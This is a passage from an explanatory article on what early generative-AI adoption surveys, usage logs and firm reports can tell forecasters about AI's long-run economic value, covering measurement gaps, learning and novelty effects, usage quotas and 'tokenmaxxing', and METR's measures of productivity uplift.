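# What Early AI Adoption Can Tell Forecasters About AI's Eventual Economic and Strategic Value

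## What do early AI adoption figures measure?

Early AI adoption figures measure who uses artificial intelligence, how much, and with what reported benefit, in the years before people's habits and organisations have adjusted to it. Most concern generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. It reached a mass market with ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists, polling companies and statistical agencies publish new figures every few months. Forecasters use them to estimate how much AI will eventually add to economic output, and sometimes how much it will add to the power of the states and companies that lead in it.

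American workers report that generative AI saves them about 2% of their work hours. If people can do the same work in 2% less time, the economy can produce about 2% more, which is a plausible rough estimate of AI's current value. The simplest forecast uses the same figure, but this assumes that today's pattern of use is the steady state, the pattern of use and output that remains once learning, experiments and reorganisation are finished.

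How much that matters depends on whether AI is an ordinary useful tool or what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Electricity has uses across most of the economy, but it needed further inventions and a good deal of reorganisation before it produced its main economic benefits. If AI is similar, figures from its first four years cover a small and unrepresentative part of its life, but if it is an ordinary tool, they may already be close to their final level.

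Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain.

### Any use, hours assisted, time savings

News reports on AI adoption mix up four quantities. The first is the share of people who use AI at all. The second is hours assisted, the share of all work hours in which people use AI. The third is time savings, the extra hours workers say they would have needed to do the same work without AI, as a share of all work hours. The fourth is the effect that firms report on their own output and staff. These numbers differ greatly. In the best American data, the share of workers who use AI is about twenty times the share of hours it saves.

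The worker figures come mainly from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on work by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They include questions about AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, and weight the answers to match official labour statistics.

For any use, the question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It has no time limit, so a person who had ChatGPT polish one email last spring can answer yes. The wording follows a government question about computers that dates from 1984, which makes the two technologies comparable. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, show the share of employed adults who say yes rising from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Use in the previous week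 is a stricter test, and there the figure for the same quarter was 39.2%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

Hours assisted take more work to estimate. Respondents report how many days they used AI in the previous week and pick a bracket for the time per day they spent "actively using" it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) gives the example of someone who works 40 hours over five days, uses AI on several but not all of those days, and picks the bracket from 15 minutes to an hour. That person's assisted share could be anywhere from 1.3% of the week (two days of 15 minutes) to 10% (four days of an hour). Over all workers, the method gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% for November 2024. The tracker now gives a single number, 6.3% for May 2026, but it is still based on brackets of this kind.

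The word "actively" probably excludes time when an AI agent works unattended. People also overlook AI built into other software, so *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) treats its adoption rates as a lower bound.

To measure time savings, the survey team asks people who used AI for their job in the previous week how many additional hours the same work would have taken without it. They answer in brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone who did not use AI that week counts as saving zero hours. From these answers, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.41% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026.

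The lowest bracket starts at zero hours saved, so workers whom AI slowed down have no way to report it. The highest bracket has no upper limit, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves fifteen. The whole figure also depends on workers' guesses about how their week would have gone without AI. A later section covers whether workers' beliefs about their own speed match measured speed.

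Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported growth in the May results, with any use up from 40.7% six months before. The August 2026 wave was lower on every measure, with any use for work falling to 40.5%, hours assisted to 5.3% and time savings to 2.1%. Each wave has roughly 3,500 employed respondents, so chance alone would rarely move the adoption rate by almost five points, even with the extra noise from weighting. A summer lull is also an unlikely explanation, since the August waves of 2024 and 2025 had no such dip. The remaining explanations are a change in who answered the survey or a real decline, and one wave is not enough to tell which. Time savings have been steadier, at 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026, 2.17% in the second and 2.1% in August.

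Adoption levels may not be comparable across publications, even for the same waves. The 2024 paper put any use for work at 26.5% for its two main waves combined, while the current series gives 33.3% and 31.0% for those waves. Trends can be read safely only within one version of the data.

### From hours saved to output

In their 2024 paper Bick and colleagues also worked out what the time savings imply for output, using a standard production function:

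Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP, and α is capital's share of costs. AI enters as extra labour. A worker who puts in ℓ hours and saves s hours, and who spends the saved time on more production, counts as if she had worked ℓ + s hours. Wages (w) stand in for how much each person's hour produces. Adding up over workers gives the gain in output:

ΔY/Y ≈ (1 − α) × Σ(s × w) / Σ(ℓ × w)

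In November 2024, time savings were 1.4% of hours. Weighting by wages raised this to 1.9%, because AI users earn more than average. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.57, a value taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu, gave a potential output gain of 1.1%. In the same proportion, time savings of 2.17% would give a gain of about 1.7%. Treating savings of 2% of hours as a 2% gain in output is therefore roughly right, but slightly too high. Since this calculation holds measured hours and capital constant, official statistics would record the whole gain as total factor productivity (TFP).

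The assumption that people spend the saved time on more production is weak. If an employer does not know that a report now takes three hours instead of four, the worker may spend the saved hour on a longer lunch, which leaves the worker better off but output unchanged. Bick and colleagues raised this problem themselves and warned that the gains might not appear in productivity statistics for some time.

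Employers may be noticing the time that AI saves their workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, for Northeastern University in the summer of 2026. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Workplaces that use AI heavily may already have been more demanding, so the comparison does not prove that AI raised the demands. Still, it suggests that the time workers save with AI is less likely to go unnoticed as use spreads.

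### Wide but shallow

The Northeastern data strongly suggest that the 2% average reflects a few people saving a lot of time rather than everyone saving a little. In these data, 55% of workers do not use AI regularly for work, and a third both use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. When Lazer and colleagues value each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers account for 68% of the total value.

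These shares also imply a minimum for the average. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and another 24% save at least one, the average is at least about one hour per worker, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The true figure must be higher because both groups include people well above their minimum. Even this minimum exceeds the tracker's 2.1% to 2.2%. One likely reason is that the tracker's open-ended top bracket begins at about four hours, while most of the Northeastern savings come from people who report at least eight. People who claim to save a full day every week may also be exaggerating. In addition, the Northeastern survey used a nonrandom online sample, though it was weighted to match the population.

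Two other surveys suggest that much of the time AI saves comes from shortening existing steps of a job. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data from August 2026 showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job, and about a third of those users say it saves them one to two hours. The most common use, at 37%, is searching for information or technical help. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they spend.

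*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* measures AI use in individual tasks. Over four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, as listed in the government database O*NET, and asked which ones they do and which ones they do with AI. Adoption was above 20% in more than four out of five occupations. It was 87% among computer and information research scientists and 8% among receptionists. Rates for individual tasks were generally much lower. The highest was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above half. In occupations with very high adoption, most people typically use AI for something, but few use it for everything. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

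Most of the rise in hours assisted by AI must come from new users, because average weekly hours per work user were flat from November 2024 to May 2026. The FRED Blog instead concluded from the rising series that existing users are relying on AI more heavily.

Bick and colleagues offer a formula that shows why shallowness matters to a forecaster:

ΔY/Y = Σ ω × a × g

The sum runs over tasks. For each task, ω is its share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is the productivity gain when they do. With ω and g fixed, doubling every a would double the total, and most values of a are low enough to double. It is uncertain whether the next users would gain as much as the first ones. All three terms can change over time, and an adoption survey measures only a, on one date.

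Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task. Knowing the task explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding a term for the individual raises this to 44%, and age, education, sex and race account for very little of the increase. Two people with the same job and the same task list often make opposite choices. Employers, habits, beliefs and experience could all explain this, and a forecast would depend on which of them matters most.

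Usage logs, the other main kind of early data, do not rely on users' memories, but they omit people who never use a chatbot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published counts of the tasks for which people use their chatbots. Bick and colleagues explain why these counts do not measure adoption. The number of chats about a task is the product of its share of work, its adoption rate and the number of chats each instance needs, so a task can rank high because it is common or because it takes many attempts. The companies' classifiers also usually lack the user's occupation and tend to file chats under generic headings. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fall under editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. For most workers, editing is part of another task, such as drafting a contract. The three companies' task shares correlate with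 one another at only 0.08 to 0.38, and with the survey at 0.10 to 0.34.

### What firms report

The fourth measure is what executives report about their firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% use AI. More than two thirds of the executives use it themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. But 89% report no effect on labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% report no effect on employment.

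The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. US executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. US employees, asked the same questions, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

American executives expect to gain by about the end of 2028 roughly what American workers in the tracker say they have already saved. One possible reason for this mismatch is that executives cannot see a gain of this size. Sales per employee move by several per cent a year because of prices, orders and staff turnover, so an executive looking for an extra 1% will honestly answer "no effect". Workers may also be spending the saved hours on leisure or on better work that nobody bills for, or they may be overestimating the savings. Some firms may be spending the gain on training and reorganisation that their accounts do not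 treat as investment, which a later section discusses. The answer "no effect" is therefore weak evidence against a gain of 1% or 2%, but much better evidence against a gain of 10%, which executives could hardly have missed.

Census Bureau data on firms show a similar pattern for jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the Bureau's supplement from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms saw no effect of AI on total employment over six months, 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These shares were almost the same two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI.

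### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys for the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that about 41% of workers did, and the share was far higher among senior leaders of firms. Yotzov and colleagues note that published adoption rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the spread comes from differences in who is surveyed and what counts as use.

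| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Employed adults | Any use of generative AI for the job | 45.2% |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Employed adults | Use for the job in the previous week | 39.2% |
| Bick and colleagues, August 2026 | Employed adults | Any use of generative AI for the job | 40.5% |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | Workers | Use for work at least once a month | 45% |
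| Census Bureau, August 2026 | Workers | AI on the job | About 55% |
| Census Bureau, late 2025 | Firms | AI in any business function | About 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Executives in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |

Adoption figures depend heavily on how a survey words its question and how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18% with no change in what firms were doing. Gallup's threshold is looser still, since it counts people who use AI a few times a year as users and defines "frequent" use as at least a few times a week (Fortune, 2026). Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*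 (2026) reports that in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, 50% used AI in their work, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it every day. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) notes that a later study by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future also found 28% using it at least weekly.

Better survey wording would not remove all the differences between firm and worker adoption rates. The Census survey covers businesses of every size, and a simple count gives a small workshop without AI the same weight as a bank that uses it. A firm can count as a user when only one department has a licence, which pushes the firm rate above the worker rate. Unofficial use has the opposite effect, because chatbots are free or cheap and need no technical skill, so employees use them at work without asking, and the person answering the survey for the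 company may not know. Bick and colleagues compare this to the early 2010s, when office workers signed up for online file storage on their own and their IT departments found out later. Worker surveys are therefore the better guide to how much AI people use, but firm surveys are better for learning whether companies have changed the way they work, as a general-purpose technology would require, provided the questions cover more than whether the firm uses AI.

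### What an hour of use may contain

Suppose an accountant reports using AI for five hours last week. Some of that may be settled productive work, such as drafting client letters, which she will probably still do with AI in five years. Some may be exploration, or finding out what the tool can do, which brings benefits later if at all. The 10% of workers in the Northeastern survey who had tried AI for work only once or twice had done little beyond exploring.

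She may spend part of the five hours learning, doing real tasks slowly because she is still new to AI. Practice seems to matter. Users with at least six months' experience apply AI to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, or about 9% of the average worker's task list, though Bick and colleagues point out that keen people also start earlier. Among AI users in the Northeastern survey, 83% of those with formal training from their employer say they save an hour or more a week, compared with 67% of those without it.

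She may spend some of the five hours using AI because she enjoys trying something new, and that use will end by spring. Some of the use may be required, because her manager wants to see AI in the workflow whether or not it helps with that set of accounts. The hours question has one box for all five hours, and each hour adds the same amount to the 6.3%.

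## How do experimentation, novelty and learning distort time spent with AI?

Exploration, practice, novelty and compulsory use all raise the accountant's hours assisted above the time she spends getting useful work out of AI. The mix within her five hours matters to a forecaster because some kinds of hour lead to more use next year and others to less, with very different long-run levels of use.

### Exploration

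Testing a tool can be sensible even if it will probably waste your time. Mathematicians study this choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, which gamblers called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide how long to keep testing them (explore) before settling on the best one so far (exploit).

Here is an invented example with two options. A worker writes one report a week, which takes her four hours by her usual method. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI would cut this to two hours, and a 70% chance that it would stretch it to five, because she would have to correct its mistakes. For simplicity, one attempt settles the question. The expected time with AI is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 hours, so if she cared only about this week she would leave AI alone. But a good result pays off every week, and a bad one costs her a single hour,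 after which she goes back to her old method. Over N weeks:

Expected hours gained = 0.3 × 2 × N − 0.7 × 1

This is −0.1 hours for one week and 29.3 hours for 50 weeks. With 50 weeks ahead of her, the attempt is worth making even if she thinks it has only a 1% chance of success.

Now suppose ten such workers try AI in the same week, and it works for three of them. Together they spend 41 hours using it and lose one hour overall. A week later the other seven have stopped, and the three who continue spend a total of six hours with AI and save six. Use has fallen by 85%, but the net saving has risen by seven hours. Exploration inflates early hours and depresses early savings, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the first week's hours and true savings will overestimate use and underestimate value. The Harvard tracker would also miss some of the early losses, since it has no answer option for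 workers who lost time.

Real exploration takes longer than this, because users learn little from one attempt with a tool whose answers vary. It may also never end, since each new model gives users a reason to retry every task the old one failed. Some exploration is therefore probably part of steady-state use.

The example also suggests that people with many years of work ahead should explore most, because they have more time to benefit from a discovery. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found in OpenAI's records of its business customers that early-career workers send many more messages to ChatGPT than senior colleagues do. This is consistent with early-career workers exploring more, but the reason may instead be that junior jobs contain more work that suits a chatbot.

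### Learning

Once a worker has decided to use AI for a task, she still has to get good at it. Economists have a standard model of learning by doing, which Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko used in a 1996 paper on how people choose technologies. A worker picks a setting z for each job, for example how much background to put in her instructions. The ideal setting, y, varies a little from job to job. It equals θ + w, where θ is a fixed value that she does not know and w is random noise with variance σ². Her output is

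q = 1 − (y − z)²

She does best by setting z to her best guess of θ. Her expected output is then 1 − x − σ², where x measures how unsure she is about θ. After each job she sees what the ideal setting would have been, and her uncertainty shrinks:

1/x(new) = 1/x(old) + 1/σ²

If x starts at 0.4 and σ² is 0.2, her expected output is 0.40 on the first job, 0.67 on the second and 0.76 on the fifth, and it never exceeds 0.80. Because most of the improvement comes early, the average result among all users depends on how many of them are on their first few jobs. Many users are at that stage while adoption is growing fast.

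The same model explains why a skilled person may refuse a better tool. Suppose AI multiplies output by 1.5 but the worker has to start from scratch with it. Her output on the first job with AI is 1.5 × 0.40 = 0.60. An expert in the old method already produces nearly 0.80, so switching lowers her output at first, although with practice it would reach 1.20. A beginner, who would produce only 0.40 with the old method, gains from the first day. Jovanovic and Nyarko showed that an expert can be so good with an old technology that she never switches, and that less skilled people can then overtake her. Low early use among the best people in a field is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot help them.

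In 1995, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig tested a related model on Indian farmers who adopted high-yielding seeds during the Green Revolution. Farmers who did not know how to manage the new seeds were slower to plant them. Profits from the seeds rose with a farmer's own experience and that of neighbours, so the first season's profits would have understated the seeds' value. Farmers also experimented too little because they ignored most of what the village would learn from it. Office workers can likewise learn from colleagues, but not from those who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

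A farmer needs to learn how to handle one kind of seed, but an AI user needs to learn which jobs to give the tool at all. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models a tool that does well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. Tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and guesses in between, so its expected squared error at a task x, between known points a and b, is

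σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and the user cannot see where the points are. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If she can tolerate at most 6 metres, she is right to stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average makes it look safe. When the known points fall at random, a typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Benchmarks that average over gaps will then make the tool look more reliable than its users find it.

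If workers knew which tasks AI does reliably, they would use it for those and avoid it for the rest, and a tool that was not worth using blindly would become worth using. They have to learn this from experience, which Gans shows is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly. Until they do, they give AI some tasks that it does badly and keep others that it would have done well. Both mistakes hold early time savings below the level they would reach once workers have learned where AI is reliable.

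Better models can replace some of this learning. If a better model doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, and the average span under the walker's feet is 3.4 metres. She can then cross without knowing where the pylons are. A forecaster who expects large gains from both practice and better models may therefore be counting some of the same gains twice.

### Whether experienced users have learned anything

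To see whether people get better at using Claude with experience, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used its own data from one week of conversations in February, and Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The gap fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, so part of it came from experienced users bringing tasks that are more likely to succeed. After further controls for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

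Experienced users were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and understanding their prompts took almost one more year of schooling for each additional year since sign-up. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

All of this could happen without anyone learning. Suppose 100 people sign up and none of them improves. Half succeed in 50% of their conversations and half in 70%, for an average of 60%. Over six months, 35 people from the weaker half give up, and only 5 from the stronger half. If everyone is equally active, the 60 who remain average 65%, five points above a new group with the original mix. These numbers are invented, but they show that survivorship can produce a gap of the size that Anthropic found. Comparing people within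 the same task would not remove the gap if the stronger half succeed more often because they explain themselves more clearly.

Early adopters may also have been better from the start, for example if more of them had technical jobs. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says it does not observe people who signed up and later left. Experienced users may also bring harder versions of the same task, which would hide some of what they have learned. Even if learning explains the whole gap, Anthropic puts the difference at about 10% in relative terms, which would be useful but too small to turn a 2% time saving into a 10% one.

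Studies that follow the same people are a better test, because newcomers cannot change the mix of users. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 800 software developers' devices from October 2022 to October 2024. Half belonged to users of an AI assistant built into the programming software. The number of characters that AI users typed rose by 587 a month, against 75 for the others. Their deletions also rose by 102 a month, against about 8, so some of the extra typing was rework. But the study counted as AI users only people who had used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, which excludes everyone who tried it and stopped. One developer who had stopped told the researchers of "a lot of time wasted trying to craft the right prompt". People whose programming work was growing anyway may also have been keener to use AI.

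*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) compares the same 95 developers' answers at two dates, but it relies on how productive they say they feel. Developers whose main worry was becoming dependent on the tool reported the largest gains at the second date.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the research group METR, measured actual completion times and found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The slowdown did not shrink with experience of Cursor, an AI code editor, up to about 50 hours, which is four months of use at three hours a week. Few participants had more experience than that. Self-reported experience can also be unreliable, as one developer later told METR that their recorded figure was wrong and the true one was over 100 hours.

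None of these designs isolates the effect of practice. People almost certainly get better at using AI with practice, since few use any complicated tool as well on the first day as after a year, but the measured effect of individual practice ranges from nothing to about a tenth. Forecasters who rely on a steep learning curve therefore need another basis for it, such as learning by whole organisations, which a later section covers.

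### Novelty

Online companies have studied fading enthusiasm because they test thousands of small product changes and must decide within weeks which to keep. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways in which the effect of a change can drift. With a novelty effect, use starts high and declines as people lose interest, while with a primacy effect it starts low and grows as people get used to the change. One example comes from Microsoft, where the researchers work. In an experiment on its news homepage, the company replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers concluded that people had clicked because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment. Message counts for AI can also rise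 because of a problem, such as users having to ask three times to get a usable answer.

Microsoft's method for detecting such drift compares how two randomly chosen groups change over time:

δ = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T is average use in the group with the new feature, C is average use in the group without it, and the subscripts mark the first period and a later period t. Suppose use with the feature falls from 12 to 9, while use without it falls from 10 to 9 because of a holiday. Then δ = −3 + 1 = −2, because the feature added two units of use at first and none later. δ is negative when the extra use is fading and positive when it is growing.

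*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a different design, which Google developed to find out whether people who see many advertisements gradually stop looking at them. One group of users saw changed advertisements every day for months. For comparison, Google picked a new random group each day and showed it the same changed advertisements for that day only. Both groups saw the same thing on any given day, so a difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, fast at first and then slower. As a result, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

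Microsoft's formula assumes that the feature stays the same, so if a better AI model arrived halfway through, the formula would count the improvement as learning. Google's comparison avoids this because both groups use the same version on the same day. An employer could adapt it by randomly assigning the month when each team gets access to AI. After a year, it could compare teams with twelve months' experience with teams that had just started, all using the current model. The result would still combine novelty and learning, which could offset each other. To separate them, the employer would need to measure both hours of AI use and output per hour, since novelty mainly affects the hours and learning mainly affects the output per hour. National adoption figures have no such comparison groups and combine new users, better models, growing skill and fading interest in a single total.

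Other products give a rough idea of how large the drift can be. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who agreed that novelty effects are common but usually change the size of an effect and seldom its direction. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In one review of 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months in 95% of cases.

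For AI, this suggests that early evidence can be trusted on the direction of an effect, but much less on its size. But the workshop's experts also warned that short-run results can be a poor guide for new products and radical changes, and a tool that writes contracts and computer code is a more radical change than a notification badge.

Some direct evidence suggests that business use of AI has not faded like a novelty. Chatterji and colleagues measured the tokens, or small pieces of text, that ChatGPT produced for OpenAI's business customers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total grew about sevenfold. Among firms that had already signed up by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. Survivorship cannot explain this second increase, because the total includes any firms that stopped using ChatGPT. However, a firm can give access to more employees each month, so new users' enthusiasm could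 hide fading interest among earlier ones. Longer answers would also raise the token count without making anyone more productive.

### Required use

Some people use AI because their employer counts how often they do. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. In the first month, only 14.8% of them tried it. The company then ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for those who repeatedly fell short.

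In the next two months, another 40% of employees used the assistant for the first time, but many were filling a quota. Of those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush at the end of each month. Gong and colleagues, who had the full text of every query, found that 31% were repeated or unrelated to work.

After three months, staff complained that the quota took too much time, and headquarters halved it. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so they switched at different times, and 15 did not switch that year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota cut queries by 29 per person per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero.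 Monthly sales by the sales staff rose 7%.

The finding about queries is convincing, and a forecaster using the company's logs from the first quota would have overestimated how much useful work employees were doing with AI. The 7% is harder to believe at face value. Each employee dropped about 26 junk queries a month, which would free less than an hour at a minute or two per query. Gong and colleagues suggest that people also shifted to more valuable uses, and the number of the most work-related queries did rise. Since a quota of 100 remained, the study cannot show how much these employees would use AI without one.

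In early 2026, "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, became a mark of a good employee at American technology companies. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes an unofficial leaderboard at Meta that gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". The company's 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, at a possible cost of more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to climb the rankings. Amazon staff reportedly gave the company's AI tool trivial tasks for the same reason, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Managers had said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees did not believe them. *The Pulse* (Gergely) reports similar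 behaviour at Microsoft and Salesforce.

Tokenmaxxing faded when companies saw what it cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, while Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting their employees' use. *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a Bain & Company consultant as saying that token costs at her large clients had been doubling almost every other month.

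Padding of this kind distorts token counts and company revenue much more than it distorts worker surveys. An agent that runs all night adds billions of tokens but no hours of active use. Forecasters who rely on token counts should therefore be the most careful about the first half of 2026. Genuine use also has diminishing returns. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) finds that, in both simulations and real developers' sessions, the chance of success rises with session length at first, then levels off or falls. Harder problems take longer, so they probably explain part of the fall in real sessions.

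Pressure to use AI can also do some good. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from a Google research programme on software teams, argues that leaderboards can push hesitant developers to try new tools. The medical-device company's quota got two fifths of its staff to try the assistant within two months. In the bandit example's terms, the employer makes workers accept a small short-term loss that they were avoiding, and those who find the tool useful may keep using it. Forced use therefore inflates the early hours but can also lead to some lasting use.

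### Two workers with the same figure

In a hypothetical example, Lena and Paul each use AI for three hours a week. Lena spends one hour on productive use, which saves her half an hour, and two hours learning, so she loses 1.5 hours overall. A year later she no longer needs the learning time, and she uses AI productively for four hours and saves two. Paul also has one productive hour that saves him half an hour, but he spends the other two playing with new features. Within a year he is bored with them and uses AI only for the productive hour.

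| | Hours with AI now | Hours saved now | Hours spent learning or playing | Net effect now | Hours with AI in a year | Hours saved in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Paul | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Lena and Paul would look the same in any adoption survey today, because both would report three hours of use and tick the box for a saving of less than one hour. In a year, Lena saves four times as much as Paul.

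A forecast for a whole workforce depends on how many people are like Lena. If fewer than two thirds are, total hours with AI will fall over the year. Total savings will rise as long as anyone is like her. With equal numbers of each type, average use falls from 3 hours to 2.5, while average savings rise from 0.5 hours to 1.25. Hours assisted can therefore fall while AI's value grows, so a forecaster who sees a decline should check the savings before concluding that AI is becoming less valuable.

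The Harvard tracker's dip in August 2026 looks a little like this. Hours assisted fell by about a sixth while time savings barely moved, as would happen if people had mainly given up hours that saved them little. But savings did not rise as they do in the example, and the dip could also reflect a change in who answered the survey. If hours assisted stay near 5% and time savings stay around 2% over the next few waves, the lost hours were probably exploration, novelty or use for show. If time savings also fall, people are giving up productive use as well.

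## How much extra output does an hour of AI use represent?

Even if every worker were fully trained, free of quotas and no longer using AI for its novelty, an hour saved with AI would not be worth exactly an hour of extra output. When some tasks become faster, people do more of them, and the extra ones are usually worth less than those they were already doing. The gain in speed can therefore be much larger than the gain in value.

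In May 2026 METR, the research group that ran the randomised trial of experienced developers, distinguished three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises speed or value. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a worker could do the tasks she did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks she does now would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more value she produces in the same hours, choosing her tasks freely both before and after. Under assumptions explained below, METR shows that

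uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

### One engineer, three answers

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which are batches of code changes that colleagues review. Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour, and she writes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

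| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%. METR supposes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a balanced mix is worth more than a lopsided one. Value then rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

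Her choices explain why value falls between the other two. With AI, she could keep her old mix and do a third more of everything, so the day she chooses instead must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Without AI, she could have done two thirds of each of her new tasks in eight hours, but she chose four documents and four pull requests. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, so the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old. Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s to measure the cost of living, which also depends on whether they price the goods people bought before or after prices changed.

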